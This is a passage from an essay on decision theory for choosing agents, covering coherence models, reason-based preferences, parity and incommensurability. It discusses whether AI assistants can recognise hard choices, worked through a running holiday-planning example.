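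A new goal can also reconcile old ones. An academic torn between teaching and research may decide to write a book based on one of her courses, which serves both. Goals can support each other in a circle. Someone wants to survive, so she wants food, so she wants a job, and then she enjoys the job so much that she wants to survive to keep it. Thagard and Millgram see no need to decide which of these is the real end, as an instrumentalist would, because on their account the agent looks for the set that fits together best, not the best route to one ultimate goal.

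### Scoring a set of goals and actions

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, turn this into a mathematical problem. Each element, here a goal or an action, goes into either an accepted set or a rejected set. Some pairs of elements have a positive link between them and some a negative one, and every link has a weight. A division satisfies a positive link if it puts both elements in the same set, and a negative link if it separates them. The coherence of the division is the total weight of the links it satisfies:

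$$W = \sum_{\substack{\text{positive links}\\ \text{within a set}}} w_{ij} \; + \sum_{\substack{\text{negative links}\\ \text{between the sets}}} w_{ij}$$

The agent should choose the division with the highest *W*. A goal with its own priority has a positive link to a special element that is always accepted, so accepting the goal adds its priority to *W*.

Suppose the traveller can spend a week in a cottage or a city, and wants both to rest and to see architecture. The cottage would help her rest (a positive link of 5), the city would let her see architecture (a positive link of 2), and she can't easily fit both trips into a week (a negative link of 4). Rest has a priority of 1 and architecture a priority of 2. These four elements, two trips and two goals, can be divided in sixteen ways. The table shows five of them, and none of the other eleven scores more than 9.

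| Accepted | Rest–cottage | Architecture–city | Cottage–city | Priorities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, city | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Rest, cottage | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Rest, architecture, cottage | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| All four | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Rest, architecture, city | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The most coherent plan is to go to the city for the architecture and give up the goal of resting. An agent that kept both goals and multiplied each one's priority by how well a trip serves it would book the cottage instead, since the cottage would score 1 × 5 = 5 and the city 2 × 2 = 4.

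Thagard and Millgram argue that replacing their procedure with a simple sum would miss the point, because the procedure selects goals as well as actions. It does, but the example shows that it selects them in an odd way. Every element in the top row is on the opposite side in the second row. This leaves the links between elements equally satisfied, so only the priorities distinguish the two plans. As a result, the traveller would never choose the cottage, however restful it was. If its link to rest had a weight of 100 instead of 5, the top three plans would each gain 95 points and the city would still win, by 108 to 107.

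The procedure also treats incompatibility as something to avoid where possible, not a strict limit. Accepting both trips scores 10, and would be the best plan if the negative link between them had a weight below 1. A designer would have to give a large weight to the negative link between any two trips that the traveller cannot combine. Thagard and Verbeurgt add that their method handles only pairs. It cannot represent a budget that covers any two of a flight, a hotel and a concert but not all three.

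### Finding the most coherent plan

Checking every division is easy with four elements, but 100 elements allow about 1.27 × 10³⁰ divisions. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the most coherent one is NP-hard. Their proof uses MAX CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so as to maximise the total weight of the links between the groups. MAX CUT becomes a coherence problem if all its links are treated as negative, so a method that always found the most coherent division would also solve MAX CUT, which is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method solves every coherence problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of elements. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) defines coherence itself as a cut, counting only the links between the accepted and rejected sets.

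Thagard and Millgram's program, DECO, looks for an approximate answer with a simple neural network. Each element has a unit, and each unit has an activation between −1 and 1. The special unit is always active, and the others start at 0. In each cycle, all the units update together. A typical rule is

$$a_j(t+1) = (1-d)\,a_j(t) + \begin{cases} net_j\,(1 - a_j(t)) & \text{if } net_j > 0 \\ net_j\,(a_j(t) + 1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

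where $a_j(t)$ is the activation of unit *j* after *t* cycles, and *d* is a small decay, such as 0.05, that pulls activations back towards 0. The input $net_j = \sum_i w_{ij}a_i(t)$ adds up the activations of the units linked to *j*, each multiplied by the weight of its link, with negative links counting as negative weights. When the activations stop changing, the program accepts the elements whose units are above 0 and rejects those below.

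On the traveller's case, this rule gives a different answer from the enumeration. With all the weights divided by 10 to fit the program's range of 0 to 1, rest has an activation of 0.1 and architecture 0.2 after one cycle. After two, the cottage has 0.05 and the city 0.04, the same 5 to 4 ratio as in the sum over fixed goals. Because the cottage is slightly ahead, the negative link between the two then drives the city's activation down. The network settles with the cottage at 0.94, rest at 0.92, architecture at 0.36 and the city at −0.86. This result means accepting both goals and booking the cottage, a plan that scores 12. Reaching the plan that scores 13 would require switching rest, the cottage and the city together, and switching any one of them alone lowers the score.

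Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that a network can get stuck in this way. On the examples they tried, it gave the same results as two other methods, apart from ties. One of those methods, semidefinite programming, is guaranteed an expected score of at least 0.878 of the maximum. The maximum here is 13, so the guarantee is only about 11.4, and a method could meet it and still send the traveller to the cottage every time.

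Van Rooij and Wright, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, object to answering the hardness result with approximate methods. They think this confuses explaining how a mind achieves a computation with attempting to achieve one. If people really do maximise coherence, a theory of how they do so has to describe a method that finds the maximum. This is a good objection to a psychological theory, but it matters less to an engineer, who can use any method that gives good results. However, a nearly maximal score can still lead to a different act from the maximum, and in this case the choice of algorithm determines which holiday is chosen.

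### Improvement or sour grapes

The city is the worse choice by the traveller's original goals, scoring 4 to the cottage's 5. After she deliberates, only architecture is left, and the city becomes the better choice because the cottage does nothing for that goal. But the network's final goals also support its own choice, the cottage, because architecture finishes at 0.36 and rest at 0.92. Since each method's revised goals favour the option it chose, they cannot show which method chose better.

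Revising goals can make sense because the original ones may have been poor guesses. Thagard (2001), in *How to Make Decisions*, describes students who first think they most want to have fun at the weekend, then realise that fun is not so important because it conflicts with studying for an exam or saving for next term's tuition. He also knew someone who made decisions by tossing a coin and noting how she felt about the result, which gave her a better idea of what she wanted. If a person can write down numbers that don't match what she cares about, we shouldn't automatically defer to the traveller's original priorities.

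Still, a conflict between two goals is not by itself evidence that one of them matters less. The students could value fun as much as ever but decide that the exam matters more this weekend. They would then lose something by staying in. The traveller has even less reason to change her mind, because she learns nothing new about rest in the example.

The procedure also has a built-in tendency towards sour grapes, the mistake of no longer wanting something because you can't have it. Suppose the cottage is fully booked, so the traveller has to go to the city. Her plan scores 9 if she still wants rest and 13 if she doesn't. Dropping the goal loses its priority of 1 but satisfies the link of 5 between rest and the cottage, because she now rejects both. The more restful the cottage would have been, the greater the weight of this link and the more she gains by dropping the goal. She would do better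 to keep the goal if the link's weight were below 1.

This could affect her later choices. Suppose the city has some quiet parks, and we add a positive link of 2 between the city and rest. When the cottage is full, giving up rest is still the most coherent plan, by 13 to 11. An assistant that followed this plan would have no reason to look for a hotel near a park.

One test for sour grapes, mentioned earlier, is whether a new preference would survive a change in what is available. The traveller's new goals fail this test even when the cottage has room, because if the city trip were no longer available, the best plans would all include rest again. Her position differs somewhat from the fox's, since she could have gone to the cottage and he could not reach the grapes, but in both cases what the agent wants depends on what it is going to get.

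A designer could prevent this by counting a positive link only when the agent accepts both elements. The best plan would then be to keep both goals and go to the cottage, and if the cottage were full, the traveller would go to the city and still want rest. Under this rule, however, accepting a goal can lower the score only if the goal has a negative link to something else. The procedure could still drop one of two goals that conflict directly, such as comfort and excitement, but it would no longer drop a goal because the chosen act fails to serve it. That is probably the right result for a holiday, but it greatly weakens the claim that choosing an act involves choosing goals.

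Coherence models describe people rather well. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, one coherence model that Glöckner studied predicts individual decisions with over 90 per cent accuracy. The same framework covers cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict, which motivates them to find beliefs that fit together. This breadth is useful in psychology, but it makes coherence a weaker guide to choosing, because people can reduce dissonance by rationalising as well as by thinking more clearly, and the coherence score can rise either way.

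The case for relying on coherence is stronger for beliefs than for decisions, because a theory of explanatory coherence can give priority to observations, which the world partly causes. DECO instead gives priority to certain goals, whose connection to what is worth wanting is less clear. Thagard and Verbeurgt concede that this problem is more serious for ethics than for science. Thagard advises students to make further checks that are not part of the score, such as whether a craving has made a goal seem more important than it is and whether there is good evidence that an action would serve the goal.

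### Preferences that follow from properties

A person's preferences can also change without one of her goals outweighing another. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) give the example of someone who used to choose food for its rich taste but, after suffering from gallstones, chooses it for its effect on her health.

In their model, each alternative has various properties, and only some of these motivate the agent at a given time. Call the set of motivating properties *M*. The agent also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. It compares two alternatives by looking only at the motivating properties that each one has:

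$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \;\geq\; \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}$$

The left side means that the agent likes *x* at least as much as *y* when *M* is its set of motivating properties, and ≥ is the weighing relation. Dietrich and List derive this structure from two axioms:

- Only motivating properties motivate. If two alternatives have the same motivating properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
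- Irrelevant additions change nothing. If new properties start to motivate the agent, but neither of two alternatives has any of them, its preference between those two stays the same.

In a companion paper, *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) call the motivating properties "reasons". They describe the axioms as necessary and sufficient for a single weighing relation to represent the agent's preferences across all its motivational states.

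Suppose the traveller ranks "quiet and architecture" first, then "quiet", then "architecture", then neither. The cottage is quiet and the city has architecture.

| What motivates her | Cottage offers | City offers | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | nothing | architecture | the city |
| Quiet and architecture | quiet | architecture | the cottage |
| Neither | nothing | nothing | neither; she is indifferent |

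At first she thinks only about architecture and prefers the city. After a week of roadworks outside her window, quiet starts to matter too, and her preference reverses, although her ranking of the combinations has not changed. If a beach had started to matter instead, and neither place had one, the second axiom implies that she would still have preferred the city.

Because the ranking is fixed, some of the traveller's preferences determine others. If she prefers the cottage to the city when quiet and architecture both matter, she must also, in the same state, prefer a silent monastery with dull buildings to a noisy town with a fine cathedral. The ranking need not be a sum of separate scores, however. She may like hot weather and like hiking, yet rank a hot hiking holiday below one with neither.

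### Which properties ought to count

An agent of this kind can lose money through changes in what it notices. A travel company shows the traveller photographs of cathedrals, and she pays €10 to exchange her cottage for the city. It then reminds her about the roadworks, and she pays another €10 to change back. Her preferences were complete and transitive each time, and her underlying ranking never changed, but she ended up with her original booking and €20 less. The usual money-pump arguments don't settle whether she was irrational, because they assume that preferences stay the same while the agent trades. If the reminder drew her attention to something important, the second payment corrected a mistake, but to say so we need a reason to think that she chooses better when she takes quiet into account.

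Dietrich and List deliberately leave this open. They consider it a psychological question which properties motivate an agent. They also distinguish motivating reasons from normative ones, which bear on the preferences an agent ought to have. For a man who prefers to drive recklessly, the danger is a normative reason to stop even if it doesn't motivate him. If normative reasons replace motivating ones in the model, it gives the preferences he ought to have. But a moral theory, or some other independent standard, has to supply those reasons first.

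A defender of expected utility might say that the best set includes every property the agent cares about. On this view, the traveller always valued quiet and the roadworks only reminded her of it, so her attention improved but her ends stayed the same. This may well be the right account of the roadworks example, but it fits the gallstones example less well, because the patient has stopped caring about rich food, not merely forgotten about it.

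Considering more properties doesn't always help in practice either. Thagard reports an experiment in which Wilson and Schooler had students choose between strawberry jams. Students who first analysed the reasons for their preferences made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suspected that the analysis had drawn their attention to relatively unimportant features. Expert opinion is at least independent of the students' own revised views, though it may be a questionable standard for what someone should enjoy.

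In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the model explains what a reason is. He regards it as a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory, which also evaluates options by their properties, except that the model lets the relevant properties vary. In his example, you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which the cup's colour is the only motivating property predicts your preference just as well. We could rule that model out by stipulating that a property counts as motivating only if it is a reason for the preference, but then we could not use motivating properties to explain what reasons are.

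### Reasons too uncertain to weigh

Reasons-based choice has also attracted people who want to do good but cannot estimate the long-run effects of their acts. *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness* (Clifton, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a choice between giving to the Against Malaria Foundation and to the Make-a-Wish Foundation. Even if the direct effects favour the malaria charity, saving a child's life might also raise or lower population growth, which might be good or bad for economic growth, resource use and the risk of a global catastrophe. These effects could be far larger than the direct ones, and nobody knows whether they would be good or bad on balance.

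Clifton starts from a simple rule that gives each reason a weight and adds up the weights of the reasons true of an act:

$$W(a) = \sum_{r \text{ true of } a} w(r)$$

Maximising expected welfare is a special case of this rule, in which each weight is an amount of welfare multiplied by its probability. Clifton doubts that our evidence supports a judgement about which charity's long-run effects have the higher expected value. If we instead use a range of values that runs from very bad to very good, a rule that favours a charity only when it does better throughout the range will favour neither.

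One option in the post is therefore to give the long-run reasons, as a group, zero weight, because they conflict and we have no principled way to compare them. The donor then decides based on the direct effects and gives to the malaria charity.

This differs from believing that the long-run effects cancel out. Suppose the direct effects of two charities were equal, and we then discovered that the first had one more small long-run benefit. If the other long-run effects had cancelled exactly, this benefit would decide the choice. On Clifton's proposal, the long-run reasons may be as hard to weigh as before, so the donor could still set them all aside, including the new benefit. The donor is then like the traveller who remained undecided between Lisbon and Barcelona after a €10 discount.

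Unlike Dietrich and List, Clifton says which reasons should affect a choice, namely those the agent can weigh by principles it endorses. But how well we can weigh a reason is a poor guide to how much it matters, and the proposal could lead a donor to ignore the largest effects of a gift. The boundary between reasons the agent can and can't weigh is also vague, as Clifton concedes, which leaves room for abuse. An airline's assistant could decide that the effects of carbon emissions are too uncertain to weigh and count only the fare. Clifton was not fully convinced by the proposal, and offered it as an option that isn't obviously irrational. A later post, *Bracketing cluelessness* (2025), sets out a more developed theory.

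### Weights and probabilities

Both models need inputs that they do not supply. In DECO's simulation of Howard's decision, the programmers gave priority to three of his goals: increasing scientific understanding, keeping his family happy and keeping himself happy. They gave most of the links a weight of 1 because they lacked detailed knowledge about him, and the result was that he should take the job. When they also gave priority to his own comfort and his family's, the result was that he should stay. The decision thus depended on which goals got priority, although Thagard and Millgram say that the coherence relations matter more than the numbers. They admit that they have not said enough about where the goals and links come from, and DECO can only adjust goals that someone has entered.

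Language models might supply some of the links. Huntsman and Thomas (2025) generated sets of propositions from known coherence graphs and tested whether language models could reconstruct the graphs from the text. They report promising results from reasoning models given a single prompt. This could save a lot of work, but it is easier to check a judgment that two statements are inconsistent than a judgment about how much a traveller's rest should count against architecture.

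Dietrich and List's model requires only a ranking of combinations of properties, not numerical weights. But ten properties can form up to 1,024 combinations, so in practice an assistant would have to infer most of the ranking from a few choices or general principles.

Probabilities fit awkwardly into DECO. A link of 0.5 between a trip and rest might mean that the trip has an even chance of being fully restful, or that it is certain to be moderately restful. The principle about judgement allows beliefs to affect the links but does not fix by how much. Similarly, under the principle about facilitation, a plan that requires more actions is less coherent, but probability theory is more precise. If a journey needs two trains, each with an independent 0.9 chance of running on time, the chance that both do is 0.81.

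Thagard's later program, HOTCO, gives each element an emotional value as well as a degree of acceptance. He compares acceptance to probability and emotional value to utility, but sees no reason to expect either to obey the corresponding mathematical rules. An agent that used HOTCO would therefore have no general protection against inconsistent bets.

Dietrich and List's basic model assumes that the agent knows which properties each alternative has, and their companion paper extends it to uncertain prospects. The model needs some extension of this kind because many ordinary reasons concern uncertain facts about the world. Schwarz points out that rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but people who carry one don't want rain for its own sake. They want to stay dry, and rain makes it more likely that the umbrella will help.

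A ranking of combinations alone cannot handle this. Suppose the traveller ranks quiet above architecture, and the cottage has a 0.8 chance of being quiet but offers her nothing else. If quiet is worth 10 to her and architecture 7, the cottage has an expected utility of 8, compared with 7 for the city. If architecture is worth 9, the city has the higher expected utility. Both assignments fit her ranking, so she would have to decide how much more she values quiet before she could choose.

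## Choosing between options that cannot be ranked

A traveller who knows exactly what Lisbon and Barcelona offer may still be unable to tell her assistant how much architecture she would give up for a cheaper trip. More facts about the cities may not help, but she still has to go somewhere. Philosophers disagree about what she can rationally do. An assistant that chooses for her has a further problem, because the usual optimisation methods do not reveal when she cannot rank the options.

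### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she criticises ethics, law and economics for assuming that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. She thinks this assumption is false of values, though it may be true of lengths and weights.

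*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) defines parity by whether the difference in value between options favours one of them and whether the size of that difference is greater than zero.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is its size above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

Her example is a choice between lemon sorbet, which is tart and refreshing, and apple pie, which is sweet and comforting. The pleasures differ a good deal, but the difference does not make either dessert better. Roughly, options are on a par if they are very different in kind but similar in overall value. A thimbleful of sorbet is not on a par with a generous slice of pie, because the pie is plainly better.

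Chang calls things "incommensurable" only when they cannot be measured in a common unit. A slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement are incommensurable in this sense, yet it is easy to choose between them. Wang calls options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal, which includes options on a par.

Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, also argues that options that cannot be ranked can still be compared, because only a comparison between them can justify a choice. If a legal career and a philosophical one could not be compared, then everyone who thought hard and concluded that they had most reason to take one of them would be mistaken, which Chang finds implausible.

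Chang also doesn't think ignorance explains these cases, because you are the authority on which dessert tastes better to you now, and once you have tried both, you have nothing left to find out. She then applies the small-improvement test, with a dollop of cream on the pie in place of the €10 discount. She grants that tasters make errors, and recommends adding enough cream to make the pie definitely better than it was. That doesn't quite answer the objection, because a pie is easier to compare with a better pie than with a sorbet. The same cream could make an obvious difference when you compare the two pies, but one too small to detect when you compare the pie with the sorbet.

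### Committing to an option

When options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can create a new reason to choose one of them. Most reasons are "given", meaning that they come from facts such as how a dessert tastes or what would satisfy a desire. "Will-based" reasons come from a person's own commitment, such as to a spouse or a cause. The traveller could commit to seeing Gaudí's buildings. She would then have most reason to go to Barcelona, and perhaps also a reason to spend her time there looking at buildings instead of lying on the beach. Alternatively, she could drift, which means choosing Barcelona without committing to anything about it.

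Will-based reasons decide a choice only when the given reasons are on a par. The traveller therefore cannot justify choosing a dirty hotel over a clean one at the same price by committing herself to dirtiness.

Chang argues that commitments create reasons and cannot be explained as beliefs, desires or intentions. On her view, to commit is to will that something be a reason, and willing this presupposes that it can succeed, just as stipulating the meaning of a word does. Her argument depends heavily on the comparison with stipulation, because presupposing success does not show that it is possible; a person casting a spell also presupposes that the spell can work. Someone who doubts that the will has this power could say that the traveller has only acquired a new end, as Schmidtz's Kate did when she settled on surgery.

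On either account, it is hard to say that committing leads to a better choice. Neither city served the traveller's original goals better, and the reasons she has just created are bound to make Barcelona look better. For Chang, the benefit lies in how the traveller chooses, because by committing she governs her own life when the facts leave her free to do so.

An AI assistant could help someone choose between such options. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, considers a person torn between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. Talking to a language model might prompt her to think that she wants to take responsibility for other people's well-being. She might also adopt a reason from the model's text that had not occurred to her. Villiger thinks the reason is hers in both cases, provided she recognises and endorses it. If she merely did whatever the model recommended,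 she would not have committed herself to anything.

### Goodman's limit on AI

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses Chang's theory to argue that AI cannot resolve hard choices. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces every good and bad aspect of a result to one number. Given any two numbers, either they are equal or one is greater, so numbers cannot represent parity. Goodman also rejects Russell's plan for machines that learn what people want by observing them because, he argues, part of what a person values does not exist until she commits herself.

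Goodman's argument works against an agent that scores each option and chooses the one with the highest score, but it does not cover every system that developers train with a score. In training, the objective function scores the system's output, which need not be a set of scores for the options. For example, a developer could give an assistant a numerical reward for answering "neither" whenever the traveller would say the same.

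Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and must treat men and women fairly. One definition of fairness requires that equally good candidates have the same chance of being recommended, whatever their sex. Another requires that men and women be recommended at the same overall rate. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three plausible conditions on fair scoring generally cannot all hold, even approximately, and concludes that the competing definitions are on a par.

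The proof does not establish that. The cheapest flight and the fastest flight are usually different too, and one may still be clearly better for the traveller. Goodman argues separately that fairness is an "essentially contested" concept, meaning people can disagree about it indefinitely with good arguments on each side. This makes parity more plausible, though a critic could say that we should also expect lasting disagreement if the question is merely very difficult.

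Goodman adds that delegating such choices to AI would be unconscionable, because people should decide for themselves what matters to them. This could be true even if Goodman is wrong that machines cannot make such choices. For example, a company might have good reason to choose its own definition of fairness even though a machine could choose one for it.

### When no option is best

An agent may have no best option either because its preferences are incomplete, like the traveller's over Lisbon and Barcelona, or because they run in a circle, like those of the academic in Gustafsson's money pump. Jitendranath argues in *Optimization and Beyond* that only incompleteness makes a choice hard. He calls a choice hard when no option is rationally justified, which is a stricter condition than the options being incommensurable.

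Jitendranath criticises a rule that the economist Amartya Sen proposed for incomplete preferences, which allows an agent to choose any option as long as no other available option is better. Sen calls such options maximal. Both Lisbon and Barcelona are maximal, so the traveller may choose either. Jitendranath objects that the same rule would give Sophie a justified choice when a Nazi guard makes her decide which of her two children will live, which he considers as clear a case of a hard choice as there could be.

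He supports this with a proof that three claims cannot all be true:

- Hard choices exist.
- If some option is maximal, the choice is not hard.
- If choosing from a set is not hard, and choosing between a new option and any option selected from that set is not hard, then adding the new option does not make the choice hard.

We can see the conflict by starting with one option, which is maximal because it has no rivals. At least one of any two options is not worse than the other, so Sen's rule justifies a choice from every pair. We can then use the third claim to add options one at a time without ever reaching a hard choice.

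The proof adds less to the case against Sen than it seems. If preferences contain no cycles, every finite set has a maximal option, so Sen's rule implies that no choice from such a set is hard in Jitendranath's sense. The third claim is needed only when preferences contain cycles. Someone who accepts Sen's rule can therefore reject the first claim and say that choices between unranked options were never hard in this sense.

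Sen defends the rule with the story of a donkey that starves because it cannot rank two haystacks. Each haystack is better than starving, so it should eat one of them. Jitendranath replies that the threat of starvation gives the donkey a reason to treat the haystacks as equally good, which completes its ranking. But the threat is a reason to eat rather than not eat, and doesn't show how the haystacks compare. Adding a few straws to one of them might still leave the donkey without a preference. Sen seems right that the donkey is justified in eating from one haystack, even if nothing justifies choosing that one over the other. Sophie may similarly have reason to save a child but no reason to choose one child over the other. Jitendranath's sense of "hard" does not distinguish whether choosing an option is justified from whether choosing it over the other is justified.

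When preferences form a cycle, he proposes treating all the options in it as equally good and picking any of them. He relies mainly on a principle he calls κ: if *x* is a justified choice from a set, and *y* is a justified choice from *x* and *y* alone, then *y* is a justified choice from the set with *y* added. The academic is justified in choosing the full professorship over the associate post, and the assistant post over the full professorship. By κ, the assistant post is then a justified choice from all three, although she prefers the associate post to it. The same reasoning justifies choosing either of the other two posts.

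The principle sounds right because we normally assume that whatever beats the best member of a set also beats the rest. That assumption is transitivity, which fails in a cycle, so κ is least secure in the cyclic cases where Jitendranath needs it. If we reject κ in those cases, an agent with circular preferences may have no justified choice after all.

### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

Engineers usually build agents with several objectives in one of two ways, and Wang argues that neither lets an agent recognise a hard choice. He calls this the identification problem.

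One method is a weighted sum. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for low cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. With weights of 0.5 each, both cities total 6.5, and the assistant reports a tie. If a small discount then raises Lisbon's cost score to 8.2, its total rises to 6.6 and the assistant books Lisbon. But the traveller still has no preference, which shows that the cities were not tied for her, since the discount would have broken a tie.

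Planning software for self-driving cars combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one weighted score and picks the path that scores best. Engineers set the weights by testing which ones make the car drive well, and Wang notes that nobody claims the weights express a defensible ethical judgement.

The other method finds the Pareto front, the set of options that no alternative improves on in one respect without doing worse in another. It looks more promising than the first because Lisbon and Barcelona both stay on the front after the small discount. But they would also both stay there if Lisbon's cost score rose to 10, even though the traveller might well prefer Lisbon then. Wang gives a more extreme example, a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are Pareto optimal, because each provides something the other does not.

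A Pareto front also does not distinguish hard choices from ties. Someone may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Neither bundle has more of both fruits, so both are on the front, as they would be if she could not rank them.

Wang does not fault the method for this, since researchers mostly use it to discard bad options. Bertsimas and colleagues, for example, simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers in the United States, such as ranking patients by urgency minus a penalty for distance. They plotted the results for total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance, and left policymakers to choose among the rules on the front. Wang objects instead that no later step in the usual methods recovers the distinction between a hard choice and a tie.

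He gives three reasons why this matters. First, if several weightings of fairness and efficiency are acceptable, aligning a system with one precise weighting misrepresents the values it is supposed to follow. Second, data about people's choices may mislead a system that assumes a preference behind every choice. Third, we would distrust Sartre's student if he had found it easy to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, so we may distrust a machine that never finds a choice hard.

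The point about distrust is the weakest, because people don't distrust a route planner that treats every choice of route as easy. Wang acknowledges that ordinary computer programs have never been able to recognise hard choices, and that this has caused little concern. He thinks the problem becomes more pressing as AI systems take on more general tasks with less supervision.

### An ensemble of weightings

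Wang's proposed solution builds on a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person facing such options to a jury whose members rank them differently. Wang suggests giving an agent several permissible sets of weights and letting it form a preference only when all the sets favour the same option.

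With two weightings, the traveller's choice looks like this:

| Weight on cost | Lisbon | Barcelona | Lisbon, cost score 8.2 | Lisbon, cost score 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 6.35 | 6.65 | 6.44 | 6.80 |
| 0.55 | 6.65 | 6.35 | 6.76 | 7.20 |

Barcelona scores 0.3 higher than Lisbon on the first weighting and 0.3 lower on the second, so the assistant has no preference. If Lisbon's cost score rises to 8.2, the weightings still conflict. If it rises to 9, Lisbon wins on both and the assistant books it. The change comes at about 8.67, where Lisbon ties with Barcelona on the first weighting. The ensemble thus distinguishes a small improvement from a large one, which neither the weighted sum nor the Pareto front does.

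The result depends on how far apart the weights are. If the weights on cost had been 0.49 and 0.51, the small discount would have been enough to decide in favour of Lisbon. Somebody has to decide which weightings are permissible, and Wang offers no method for this. He presents the ensemble as a conceptual proposal and leaves it to engineers to work out whether it is feasible.

The ensemble is also poor at identifying ties. With two objectives and two different weightings, two options have equal totals under both only if they score the same on each objective. Suppose a room costs €100 with breakfast or €90 without, and the traveller can buy the same breakfast next door for €10. The two offers may be equal for her, but an assistant that varied the weight on breakfast would classify this as a hard choice. To avoid this, a designer would need to fix some exchange rates and vary others.

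With more than two options, unanimity does not determine which ones the assistant may choose. If Porto is added with a score of 6.4 on both objectives, it scores 6.4 on every weighting. It comes second to a different city on each of the two weightings, so no city beats it on both, and Sen's rule would allow it. A rule by the philosopher Isaac Levi, which Jitendranath describes as a standard proposal for such cases, would exclude it. Levi allows only options that are best on at least one permissible weighting, and he counts any mixture of permissible weightings as permissible too. Porto is never best, because Lisbon or Barcelona always scores at least 6.5. A cautious traveller might still favour Porto, because it is never more than 0.25 short of the best city, while each of the others can be 0.3 short.

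All these calculations assume that someone can score each city on architecture. Chang's view suggests that this is sometimes impossible, since Gothic churches and Gaudí's houses might be on a par as architecture. She points out that a familiar inference then fails. If two hotels are on a par for charm and one is cheaper, the cheaper one is not necessarily better overall. An ensemble could allow for this by varying the scores as well as the weights, but this would produce more conflicts.

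### Ignorance of the right weights

The conflict between 0.45 and 0.55 may arise because both weights are permissible, in which case Lisbon and Barcelona are incommensurable, or because the traveller has a definite weight that the assistant does not know.

Wang distinguishes his ensemble from robust optimisation, a family of methods for choosing well when some quantities are uncertain. He says those methods use continuous ranges of weights and assume that one weight is correct, while his ensemble uses a set of precise weightings without assuming that one of them is correct.

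The first difference has no effect on the traveller's case, because checking the two ends of the range gives the same answer as checking all of it. Lisbon's lead over Barcelona changes linearly with the weight on cost, so if Lisbon wins at 0.45 and at 0.55, it also wins at every weight between them.

The second difference is real, but it concerns what the weights mean. Two assistants could run the same calculation and find the same conflict even if one's designer included both weights because both were acceptable and the other's because she did not know which was right. The ensemble alone therefore cannot distinguish incommensurability from ignorance, though it can record the distinction once someone has drawn it.

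The distinction affects what the assistant should do next. If it thinks the traveller's weight on cost is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.55, both cities have an expected utility of 6.5. The small discount raises Lisbon's to 6.6, so an expected-utility maximiser would book it, while under Wang's rule the assistant would still have no preference. An assistant that doesn't know her weight would also benefit from asking. Before the discount, choosing at once gives an expected utility of 6.5, while learning her weight first gives 6.65, whichever weight she has. If she has no definite weight, her answer cannot provide that gain, although asking may give her a chance to form a preference.

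Asking her questions could therefore supply some of the evidence that the ensemble lacks. If repeated questions narrow the range, it probably reflected the assistant's ignorance. If she understands the trade-off and still cannot settle it, incommensurability becomes more likely. But an epistemicist, who holds that there is a correct ranking she has failed to work out, would also expect her to be unable to settle it.

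Villiger sketches another approach, in which a program flags possible parity when the values differ in kind, neither option dominates the other, and the data fit several explanations equally well. These signs could help an assistant decide when to ask. But they would not rule out ignorance, because an assistant that knew too little to rank the options would also have data that fit several explanations.

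### Language models as decision-makers

Wang exempts language models from his argument about optimisers. When someone asks a model to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, it predicts a likely continuation of the text. He regards this as playing the part of a decision-maker, because the model is not weighing objectives of its own, such as seafood, sunshine or a cheap flight. He says the same of models that can take actions directly, since they have the same structure. He prefers to treat language models as advisers.

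Requiring a decision-maker to have wants would exclude too many systems. A self-driving car's planner does not want a comfortable ride, yet Wang counts it as a decision-maker. Predicting text does not rule out choosing either, because it describes only how a system produces its output, not what that output does. If an assistant built on a language model compares two trips and pays for one, the traveller goes on that trip. Agents that can search, book and pay therefore count as decision-makers in the sense that matters to the traveller.

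It may hold in the narrower sense that we cannot readily find a set of objectives inside a language model and observe how the model weighs them. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives this some support. Their models' rankings of outcomes predicted the models' choices, but had no visible effect on how well the models worked for the outcomes they ranked highly.

Wang faces a different difficulty if language models count as decision-makers, because his argument about optimisers may then not cover all current agents. He replies that developers combine objectives into a single score during training, so the trade-offs have already been made. This reply has the same gap as Goodman's argument, because a model trained with a single score need not calculate one when it compares two holidays.

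Wang also says that no study has shown a language model identifying incommensurable options. Studies of whether models choose rationally assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Studies of moral dilemmas look for conflicts between principles, but such conflicts show only that neither option is better in every respect. Measuring a model's uncertainty would not help either, because a model that gives Lisbon and Barcelona a probability of 0.5 each may be unsure, indifferent or without a preference. These are good criticisms of the studies, but they do not show that language models lack the ability.

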